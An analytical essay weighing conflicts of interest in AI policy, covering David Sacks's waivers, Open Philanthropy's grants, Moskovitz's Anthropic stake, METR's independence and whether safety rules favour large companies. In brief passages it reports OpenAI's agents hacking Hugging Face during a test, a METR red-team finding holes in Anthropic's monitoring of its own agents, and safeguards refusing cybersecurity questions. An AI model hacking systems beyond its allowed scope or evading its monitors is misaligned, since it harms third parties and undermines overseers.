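A financial tie to a large technology company is weak evidence that an AI professor's opinion was bought, because such ties are common. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 88 percent of the AI professors they could classify at four leading universities had taken money from a large technology company at some point. Suppose that every professor whose opinion was bought has such a tie, and that 88 percent of the rest do too. Finding a tie then multiplies the odds that the opinion was bought by 1.14, which would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 11 percent. Cofounding a company is much rarer than accepting a grant and gives a professor far more to lose, so it deserves more weight. How much more depends on how many cofounders hold the opposite opinion, and a list of sceptics' companies leaves them out.

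### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks is a different case because he made policy. Trump named him AI and crypto czar in December 2024, and he served as a "special government employee", a category meant for people who work for the government no more than 130 days a year. A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The person who appointed an official can waive the ban after deciding that the official's financial interest isn't large enough to affect their integrity.

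Sacks received waivers for both parts of his job. The first, dated 5 March 2025, covered cryptocurrency. Ben Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million of crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, but kept some stakes that were hard to sell. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, his critics complained that his financial disclosure form was not public, so nobody outside the government could check the facts behind the waiver. In June the White House posted a second memo, which said he was selling his holdings in AI model developers and the largest data-centre companies, such as xAI and Meta (Axios, 2025).

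On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation into the investments David Sacks still held. According to the passage that AlterNet quotes, he had 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help "directly or indirectly". The reporters concluded that he had "positioned himself to personally benefit" and that some of his advice had run counter to national security recommendations and alarmed White House colleagues. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called on him to resign. In Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis and amounted to a pardon in advance.

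Sacks denied the charge, saying on his podcast that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars in promising companies and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He added that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. He hired a defamation law firm, which wrote to the Times before publication, and accused the paper of ignoring facts that didn't suit its story. The Times stood by its reporting. Altman was among the technology executives who defended him, according to Fortune (2025), although Altman had once asked the Senate to license the most powerful models.

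Sacks may well have lost money overall, since shares in AI companies rose steeply after he sold. But only the investments he kept can still influence his decisions, and they would gain from policies that help AI companies, however much the sales cost him. His reply therefore answers the charge that he took the job to get rich, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

The 449 investments with "ties to AI" made up 63 percent of Sacks's technology investments, and by late 2025 a company could qualify just by adding a chatbot to its software. The count doesn't show how much each stake was worth or how much of it belonged to Sacks himself. He sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, which train very large models and would bear the cost of rules like SB 1047. Craft Ventures' remaining investments included Replit, a startup that makes AI coding tools, according to the Revolving Door Project's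 *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). A safety law limited to the most expensive models would barely affect a company like that, so the stakes Sacks kept are a weak explanation for his doubts about catastrophe.

Sacks's investments are a better explanation for his campaign against state laws. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that Sacks had helped to shape. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Michigan Public reports that most of the 100 or more state laws deal with deepfakes or require companies to be open about how their models work, and small companies may have to comply with laws like these. But OpenAI, Google and a16z had lobbied for the same measure for months, and Sacks's first few attempts to promote the idea had failed. An adviser with no investments might also have recommended it.

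Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and one of the order's fiercest opponents, said that Sacks's conflicts bothered him less than his judgement. He thought Sacks cared only about the technology industry's growth and had nothing to say about reducing the risks. Bannon proposed testing whose side Sacks was on by seeing whether he would support a government bailout if AI investments collapsed. Sacks had loudly demanded a government rescue when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. In November 2025 he wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and some weeks later that a reversal of AI investment "would risk recession". Supporting a bailout would be good evidence for Bannon's suspicion, while opposing one would count strongly in Sacks's favour because it would cost him money.

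In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter asking whether he had worked more than the 130 days allowed. The limit matters because special government employees face looser ethics rules than regular staff and can earn private pay while working for the government. By July 2026 he was no longer czar, but he co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, which Huang had joined in March.

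### Sceptics with little to gain

Financial motives don't easily explain the views of some of the best-known sceptics. Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton, argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. They also oppose acting on such estimates as a precaution. Casper and colleagues put them in the same broad coalition as Casado. But most of the book warns people against AI products that don't work, a message that companies selling AI wouldn't pay for. Kapoor did once work as an engineer at Facebook. Both now have reputations and book sales that depend on scepticism, and people who warn of AI catastrophe have a similar interest in alarm.

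Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, an independent research centre, took LeCun's side in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Mitchell's institute relies largely on grants and gifts, but she had no AI company to defend. Critics who attribute LeCun's position to his employer would need a different explanation for Mitchell's.

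Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is often counted among the sceptics because he doubts that language models will ever be as capable as their makers claim. He sold an AI startup to Uber in 2016 and later cofounded a robotics company. Yet he asked the Senate for strict AI regulation in May 2023, at the same hearing as Altman, and he supported SB 1047. His support for regulation makes him a poor example of industry-funded doubt.

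These examples show that people can reach sceptical conclusions without a large financial stake, but LeCun and Li might still have been a little less certain without theirs.

### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Opponents of SB 1047 accused Dan Hendrycks of writing a law whose safety assessments and yearly audits would create customers for his own company. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill, and was a cofounder of Gray Swan, which looks for weaknesses in AI models and sells protection against them. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was going through the legislature.

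The accusation had substance. The bill's pre-release assessments were close to Gray Swan's business, although its audits would have checked whether developers were following their safety rules, which isn't quite what the company sells. By the direction test, the bill helped him. The test gives a different result for one of his cofounders, Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board that August, shortly before OpenAI publicly opposed the bill.

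Hendrycks responded within weeks by announcing that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and keep advising it without pay. He challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to prove their motives by doing the same. He had taken a similar precaution at Elon Musk's company xAI, which he advised for a salary of one dollar and no shares.

Giving up his shares was a better answer than a denial, because it let outsiders see whether Hendrycks would change his opinion. He went on supporting the bill. Sacks also went on opposing state AI laws after he sold his holdings in xAI and Meta, but few of his critics took that as proof of sincerity. In both cases, divesting shows only that the person didn't need those particular shares to hold the view. The evidence is somewhat better for Hendrycks, because he gave up his whole stake in the company that people had complained about, whereas Sacks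 kept hundreds of investments.

Hendrycks's challenge to the venture capitalists was less fair than it sounded, because owning shares in startups is their job and most of the money belongs to their investors. He also told a reporter that they would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If so, their opposition was not evidence against the bill. But his opponents could have said the same about him, since he had spent years warning about AI and was likely to support almost any bill to make it safer.

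After giving up the shares, he still had a financial tie to the Center for AI Safety, which depended on donors. Goldman's article for Fortune named one donor, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that critics of AI risk advocates mention most often.

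## Philanthropic grants to AI risk advocacy

Many of the best-known groups that warn about AI catastrophe, including the Center for AI Safety, depend on the same few rich donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype cofounder, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose advisers study applications and recommend grants. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark helped found, campaigns for limits on AI and also makes grants to others. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants in 2015, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin gave it its largest donation in 2021.

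### Sums and recipients

Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an analysis that put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at about $336 million between 2017 and 2024, or 12 percent of the $2.8 billion it gave away. That averages $42 million a year. Annual spending has since increased. According to Longterm Wiki, a single call for technical research proposals in 2025 offered roughly $40 million.

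A September 2026 Townhall column says Moskovitz has spent more than $1 billion on "AI safety advocacy". If the $336 million figure is right, he would have had to give over $660 million in the following two years to reach that total. The bigger problem is the word "advocacy", because much of the money pays for research and training.

The table shows some of the largest grants. The older figures come from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newer figures come from the recipients' own pages, MATS's *Financial Transparency* and Epoch AI's *Funders*.

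| Recipient | What it does | Money from Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | $55 million before its 2019 launch, $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | AI developer, a nonprofit at the time | $30 million in 2017 |
| Center for AI Safety | Organised the 2023 statement on extinction | $5.2 million in late 2022 |
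| RAND | Policy research organisation | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in spring 2023 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | Pays technology fellows in Washington | About $2.9 million in 2022, $11.8 million in 2023 |
| MATS | Trains AI safety researchers | At least $15.5 million in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Measures AI progress | At least $8.6 million in 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026 |

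MATS and Epoch AI have together received about $50 million since the start of 2025. Neither exists mainly to campaign for laws, but a funder can shape a field through honest research, as the cigarette companies' committee did. A donor who pays for hundreds of people to study how AI might go wrong will probably get more findings about those risks. Who pays people to look for reassuring findings also matters when weighing the evidence, and for AI it is usually the companies that sell it.

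### Horizon's fellows

In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the year before. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

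Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the attention to extinction would distract legislators from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also thought that experts funded by Open Philanthropy might push for licensing, which only some companies could afford, and that this would entrench the leading ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, the likely beneficiaries, both had financial and personal links to Moskovitz.

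Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources" and so help smaller rivals. Whether he was right depends on how a given rule treats small firms. The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman asked the Senate for it in May 2023, but in June Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark wrote that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". By the direction test, a fellow who promoted licensing was helping OpenAI and opposing the stated position of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

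Levine also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were working as its consultants. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that partly contradicts this. According to the document, the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though no particular worldview was expected.

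Open Philanthropy published the names of all fifteen fellows in the programme's first class, ten of them working on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Three had worked at institutes that study extreme risks, but others had quite different interests. Michael Yang had worked on algorithmic fairness and went to a civil liberties group to study equity in government technology. Krystal Jackson had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which Politico later named among the groups trying to turn Washington's attention back to present harms. These backgrounds suggest that Open Philanthropy did not select strictly for people who feared extinction.

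Anyone could use the published list to look up who the fellows were and where they worked. This also undermines Lazzaro's (2023) claim in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". David Skaggs, a former chairman of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, complained, more convincingly, that paying the fellows through Horizon made the original donor harder to see.

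Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Such a strict rule would also affect other programmes. Horizon pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which also pay for congressional fellows. Zwetsloot said that government offices would ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. He hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

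By 2025 the Horizon fellowship programme had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI or against heavy regulation. The newspaper's most specific suspicion was about Senator Jim Banks, who had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The fellow had an opportunity to influence it, but a senator who distrusts China could have wanted such a bill anyway.

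### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been CSET's founding director and was well known in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI as a major danger. Open Philanthropy made two grants to RAND in spring 2023 for him to spend at his discretion. That September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. RAND called him "financially disinterested", and he left the trust that December.

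On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Earlier that month, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's work had "informed" new export controls and a major White House action due the following week. RAND's critics connect the grants to the order. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, had told Politico that the money had no bearing on its recommendations and that strict guidelines prevented funders from influencing its analysis.

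Matheny's remark is decent evidence that RAND had some effect, although heads of think tanks like their staff to feel influential. It is poor evidence that the grants produced the advice. On 19 April 2023, the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott sent a detailed licensing plan to several people in a network of policy groups. He said he had already shown it to about 40 congressional staff, so someone had been working on the idea for a while. Alstott asked the recipients to keep the plan off the public internet. Hiday said this was because it wasn't finished, but if Alstott had already shown it to that many staff, it was probably ready for critics to see too.

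The order did not include licensing, which Alstott wanted and Matheny later recommended to a House committee. Even if RAND shaped the reporting rules, it failed to get the policy that would have done most to shut out small firms.

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend its grants to RAND, so RAND passes that part of the control test. But the funder already knew him well from CSET, so it had little need to control what he wrote. CSET was more exposed to pressure, since Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of its money, according to Politico. CSET says it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research. Nobody has published evidence that the funder suppressed a CSET paper, though an organisation that depends so heavily on one funder has a reason to be careful even if nobody asks it to be.

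### Funders who own shares in Anthropic

Townhall's column wrongly says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced that Tallinn led the $124 million round and listed Moskovitz among the other investors, along with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Tallinn invested again in the second round, which Anthropic says Sam Bankman-Fried led. The columnist, Erick Erickson, admitted that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had written nearly all of the column. Correcting the mistake doesn't clear the funders of the accusation, because Tallinn also funds groups that warn about AI, but it does mean that he, not Moskovitz, had the larger role.

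The value of Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic has grown greatly. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* collects Forbes' estimates. He and Tuna moved shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and Forbes valued them at $500 million that November. Forbes later put the holding at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. That is at most $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, though a stake of less than 1 percent doesn't give its owner control of the company.

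Moskovitz said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. He had promised in 2023 that any returns would go to philanthropy. This is a good answer to the charge that he is trying to get richer, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. The foundation can give away more if Anthropic prospers, and its staff decide which critics and supporters of Anthropic's policies receive grants. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, pointed out that the shares had not gone to his organisation, but this matters less because Moskovitz and his wife provide most of its money.

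If a new law raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent, the foundation's stake would gain up to $77 million. If a strict law or a forced pause cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, the stake would lose up to $770 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in its first eight years. A donor who wanted to increase the value of its shares would therefore support advocates of mild rules and avoid those who want to stop AI development.

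Open Philanthropy officials have also had personal ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. In 2023 another Open Philanthropy official, Luke Muehlhauser, was one of Anthropic's four directors, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Open Philanthropy published a conflict-of-interest policy covering its grant decisions. Such a policy can keep an official like Karnofsky out of a particular decision, but the colleagues who make it will still know about his marriage.

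### Is METR independent?

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and he named METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, as an example. The writer Bass (2026) responded in a post, calling METR part of a "regulatory capture machine". Protos, which did not verify the claim, reported that the post drew nearly five million views.

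Bass argues that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic because the main funder of the network it belongs to is Moskovitz's foundation, whose portfolio is mostly Anthropic shares. He concludes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

The American Conservative states that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds METR in part, but offers no evidence. METR says on its website that it has taken no money from AI companies, and the donors it names do not include Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. It does name the Audacious Project (housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and a British government institute. However, the list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which may pass on money from donors METR doesn't name, so Moskovitz may still have contributed.

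Bass also turned Forbes' upper limit into a minimum by saying the shares were worth "more than" $7.7 billion. The shares may not make up most of the portfolio, either. The Good Ventures Foundation's latest tax filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and doesn't name Anthropic. If the other assets have kept their value, even $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares would be about 43 percent of the total.

A better version of the charge concerns Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. METR's statement lists support recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs his money. Schmidt, whose foundation is also listed, invested in the same round. The statement gives no amounts, so it is impossible to say how much METR would lose if either man withdrew. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably has enough donors to survive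 losing one.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in a forum post that the organization was open to donations from employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading companies, but it still accepts large amounts of free use of their models, which it needs for its tests.

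Sacks had put the charge more carefully than Bass, saying that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR had recently hired the researcher Joe Benton from Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a critical essay, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair standard, but few people can test the most advanced models, and most of them have worked with one another.

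#### What Anthropic can hold back

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR as an organisation owns no shares in Anthropic and is mostly independent of it financially, but it relies on Anthropic for access, which the company can withdraw. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

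Three weeks later METR published the first result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say when a finding depended on something Anthropic had cut.

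Anthropic's control over what readers can see is a much more serious weakness than anything in the donor list. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, a company's right to review a paper before release halved readers' trust. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence may well be genuine, since training methods are valuable secrets. But readers have to accept METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and that evidence might embarrass the company that withheld it.

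METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had reported publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, which METR read. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

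Bass might answer that a faster Anthropic sounds more impressive and more alarming, so the correction still helped the company. Other reviews are harder to explain this way. METR's *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work between October 2025 and November 2026. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR and another research group did the same to OpenAI and also found several. These summaries don't show how severe the flaws were, but METR looked for the same problems in both companies and published that it found them.

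Other evaluators besides METR have ties of their own. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. The payment is a small part of Accenture's income, but it comes directly from the company being evaluated, so critics who think METR's indirect funding disqualifies it should be more worried about Accenture.

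### Advocates whom the funders left out

The natural comparison group is people who fear AI catastrophe but do not get this money. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has complained that effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence with the AI companies. PauseAI's position is stricter than that of most of the think tanks in the table. So people do not seem to need the money to believe in the danger, though the grants may have favored groups that propose milder remedies.

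This fits what a donor with Anthropic shares would want, and is the best evidence for that reading. A grant-maker may instead think street protests don't work, or value access to the companies for its own sake, as Elmore's complaint implies. Open Philanthropy also gave several million dollars to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want governments to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, although those grants ended in 2020, before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic.

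Tallinn's record fits the theory less well. In March 2023, two years after leading Anthropic's first funding round, he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Anthropic's business plan depends on building ever more powerful models, so a ban would badly hurt the company. An investor who wanted only to raise the price of his shares would be unlikely to have helped found and support the institute.

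People outside the network also disagree with its priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the Biden White House's principles for AI, told Politico that the emphasis on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". He and Raji both want AI regulation but don't share the funders' concerns. They worried that Congress would have time for only one AI law and would use it on the wrong problem. The grants' clearest effect was probably to give the funders' concerns far more staff than the critics'. In 2025 OpenAI, which had its own suspicions about the donors, subpoenaed several advocacy groups.

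### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall says that the post drew 165 million views, and its column treats the reaction as the work of a funded network. Its evidence is as follows:

- The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people who run groups with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
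- Coxon had accepted a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022.
- The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes before he posted.
- Of 3,500 accounts that reposted him, 76 percent were foreign, in a sample taken by the researcher Parker Thayer.

The weight of the first point depends on what share of the prominent accounts that post about AI risk belong to people with money from the fund, which the column doesn't say. If the share is half, the chance that the first three would all have such funding by coincidence is one in eight. If an organised campaign would have made that certain, the evidence multiplies the odds of a campaign by eight. But if the share is four in five, the chance of coincidence is 51 percent, and the odds only roughly double. The second case may be closer to the truth, because the fund supports a large part of a small field. The leaders of the groups it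 supports are also the people most likely to be watching for a resignation like this and to welcome it.

Foreign reposts are even weaker evidence, because most people who use X live outside the United States. A post that spread worldwide would get mostly foreign reposts whether or not anyone organised it. The scholarship shows that Coxon was already interested in the subject, or at least that Good Ventures thought he was promising. He received it four years before he resigned, and before he went to work for the company he later criticised.

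The timing of the newspaper story is better evidence of planning, because Coxon must have talked to the Journal before he posted. Sources often give a newspaper an exclusive, though, and planning a resignation doesn't make its reasons false. The conservative site RedState later made a more serious charge. In *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*, Smith (2026) wrote that Coxon had denied having outside help and that new reporting showed a PR firm had been involved. RedState and Townhall have the same owner, so the two articles are not fully independent.

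If Coxon knew about the firm's work when he denied having help, he failed the accuracy test, and not by mistake. That would be a good reason to put less trust in his account of what he saw inside Anthropic, which his warning partly relies on. He worked there for no more than four months, so he may not have seen much anyway.

NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon had left before his shares vested, so leaving when he did cost him money. There is also evidence against the theory that his post served Anthropic. Townhall itself cites a CNBC report that the company's filing for its planned stock market listing will name a backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Coxon's post fed that backlash a month before the expected listing.

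Bass gets around this by treating both alarm and reassurance as good for Anthropic, since alarm brings regulation and reassurance brings customers. The theory then fits whatever Anthropic's former employees say. Rod Adams used similar reasoning about Robert Anderson's support for nuclear power.

It is not known who paid the PR firm, and this is the most useful fact still missing. If a group funded by Tallinn or Moskovitz paid, that would connect their money to the publicity, though the group might still have acted on its own. Instructions from either man would show control. If Coxon paid the firm himself, or it worked for free because its staff agreed with him, the donors' role would be limited to a scholarship and three reposts.

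## Whether large AI companies gain from the rules they ask for

Donors like Moskovitz and Tallinn can influence AI policy only through other people, but AI companies can go to legislators directly, and some have asked to be regulated. Critics say these companies expect to profit from the rules. Much of that claim can be checked without knowing what Amodei or Altman privately believes, because it is about costs and competitors.

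### How a safety rule can shut out rivals

A rule can favour large companies in four ways. Audits and paperwork have fixed costs, which burden small firms most. A licensing requirement stops a company from selling at all if it fails to get a licence. An approval queue delays everyone, but a company with models already on sale still has revenue while it waits, unlike a startup whose only product is unreleased. Finally, antitrust law normally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce, so an exemption would let the leading companies limit competition among themselves.

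In October 2023 Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, and were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would damage those models. He was most worried about licensing. A few days later LeCun wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were lobbying to capture the regulation of AI, and that a handful of companies would control the technology if they succeeded. He thought academics like Bengio were sincere but were giving the lobbyists ammunition. His account fits Yandle's model, with the professors as the Baptists, who sincerely support a rule that others profit from.

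The accusation that large AI companies gain from the rules they ask for fitted OpenAI's Sam Altman in 2023, because he had asked the Senate for licensing, which is hard to apply to models that anyone can copy and change. The accusation fitted Anthropic less well, because its co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licensing that June. Congress never passed a licensing law.

Restricting open models could also make people less safe. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face couldn't use Anthropic's models to analyse the attack because their safeguards blocked questions about cybersecurity. Hugging Face instead used GLM, a cheaper open model without those safeguards.

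### Sacks against Anthropic

Sacks revived the charge on 14 October 2025, in reply to a post by Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that, besides accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, he held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The state rules included SB 53, the lighter California law that Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

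Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed the state law only because Congress was slow. He compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine, and said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help everyone. He also said he wanted to avoid the restrictive, reactive regulation that the nuclear industry got. That is also a commercial motive, but it differs from the one Sacks alleged, because a company that accepts mild rules to head off harsh ones doesn't need to keep competitors out.

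A week later Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. His first point applies to startups that pay to use Claude, but startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic. A rule that stopped those competitors might even send Anthropic more business from its startup customers.

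By August 2026 the argument had moved on to testing before release, and Sacks was attacking a proposal for an industry body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the word "self-regulatory" a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would approve models before release. He called this a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that China would win while American models waited for approval. This is his best argument, because slow approvals would do the damage he describes whatever the body's designers intended.

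### What compliance costs

SB 53 requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a basic report when it releases the model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only developers that also had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting their affiliates, must write and publish a full safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 also uses a revenue threshold.

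There are few published estimates of what such duties cost. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a related duty, the quality-management system the EU planned to require for high-risk AI, would cost roughly €190,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €70,000 a year to maintain. At the other extreme, Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation comes to $200 million a year. The table compares both costs with three sizes of company, rounding the first up to $500,000 a year.

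| Yearly revenue | Documents and reports, $0.5 million | Embedded evaluation, $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% of revenue | 20 times revenue |
| $500 million | 0.1% | 40% |
| $20 billion | 0.0025% | 1% |

The first column is the better guide to SB 53. A charge of 5 percent of revenue could hurt a small startup, but the law doesn't require the full framework from a company that size. It doesn't apply to the startup at all unless the startup trains a model above 10^26 operations, which would have cost around $100 million when California was debating SB 1047. The full duties begin at half a billion dollars in revenue, where the cost is a thousandth of revenue. Even if the European figure is ten times too low, the cost would not be a barrier to a company that large.

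Some companies below the revenue threshold are very well funded. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it had anything to sell. If it trained a model as powerful as Google's, it would have only the basic duties under California's law. A law meant to protect incumbents would be unlikely to exempt the newcomers with the most money. In its July 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law, Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million, which would cover more companies than California's does. Sacks could fairly cite that against Amodei, but the cost to a company with $100 million in revenue would still be only half a percent of that revenue.

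A company that had just reached $500 million in revenue could not spend 40 percent of it on embedded evaluators. It would presumably need fewer of them than Anthropic does, and a contract a twentieth of the size would take 2 percent of its revenue. But nobody knows how much less a smaller laboratory would pay, because the evaluators have so far worked mostly inside the biggest ones. The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore much stronger against what Amodei asked for in 2026 than against the law that provoked Sacks in 2025.

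### "Go ahead"

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for international coordination, including with authoritarian governments, as well as embedded evaluators. He also asked Washington to consider waivers that would let American companies set safety standards together without breaking antitrust law, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Vance called the request a Trojan horse and said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging to be regulated.

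In a reply that Townhall (2026) reprints, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have room to slow down because they hold a duopoly at the frontier and say that their lead is growing. He also argued that slowing down would be in their commercial interest. He said they would face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that after the Hugging Face attack customers wanted predictable models more than powerful ones. He called it "simply good business" to trade some power for reliability. He concluded that the companies needed neither an antitrust waiver nor an approval process, and that demanding a regulatory framework first would look like "blackmail".

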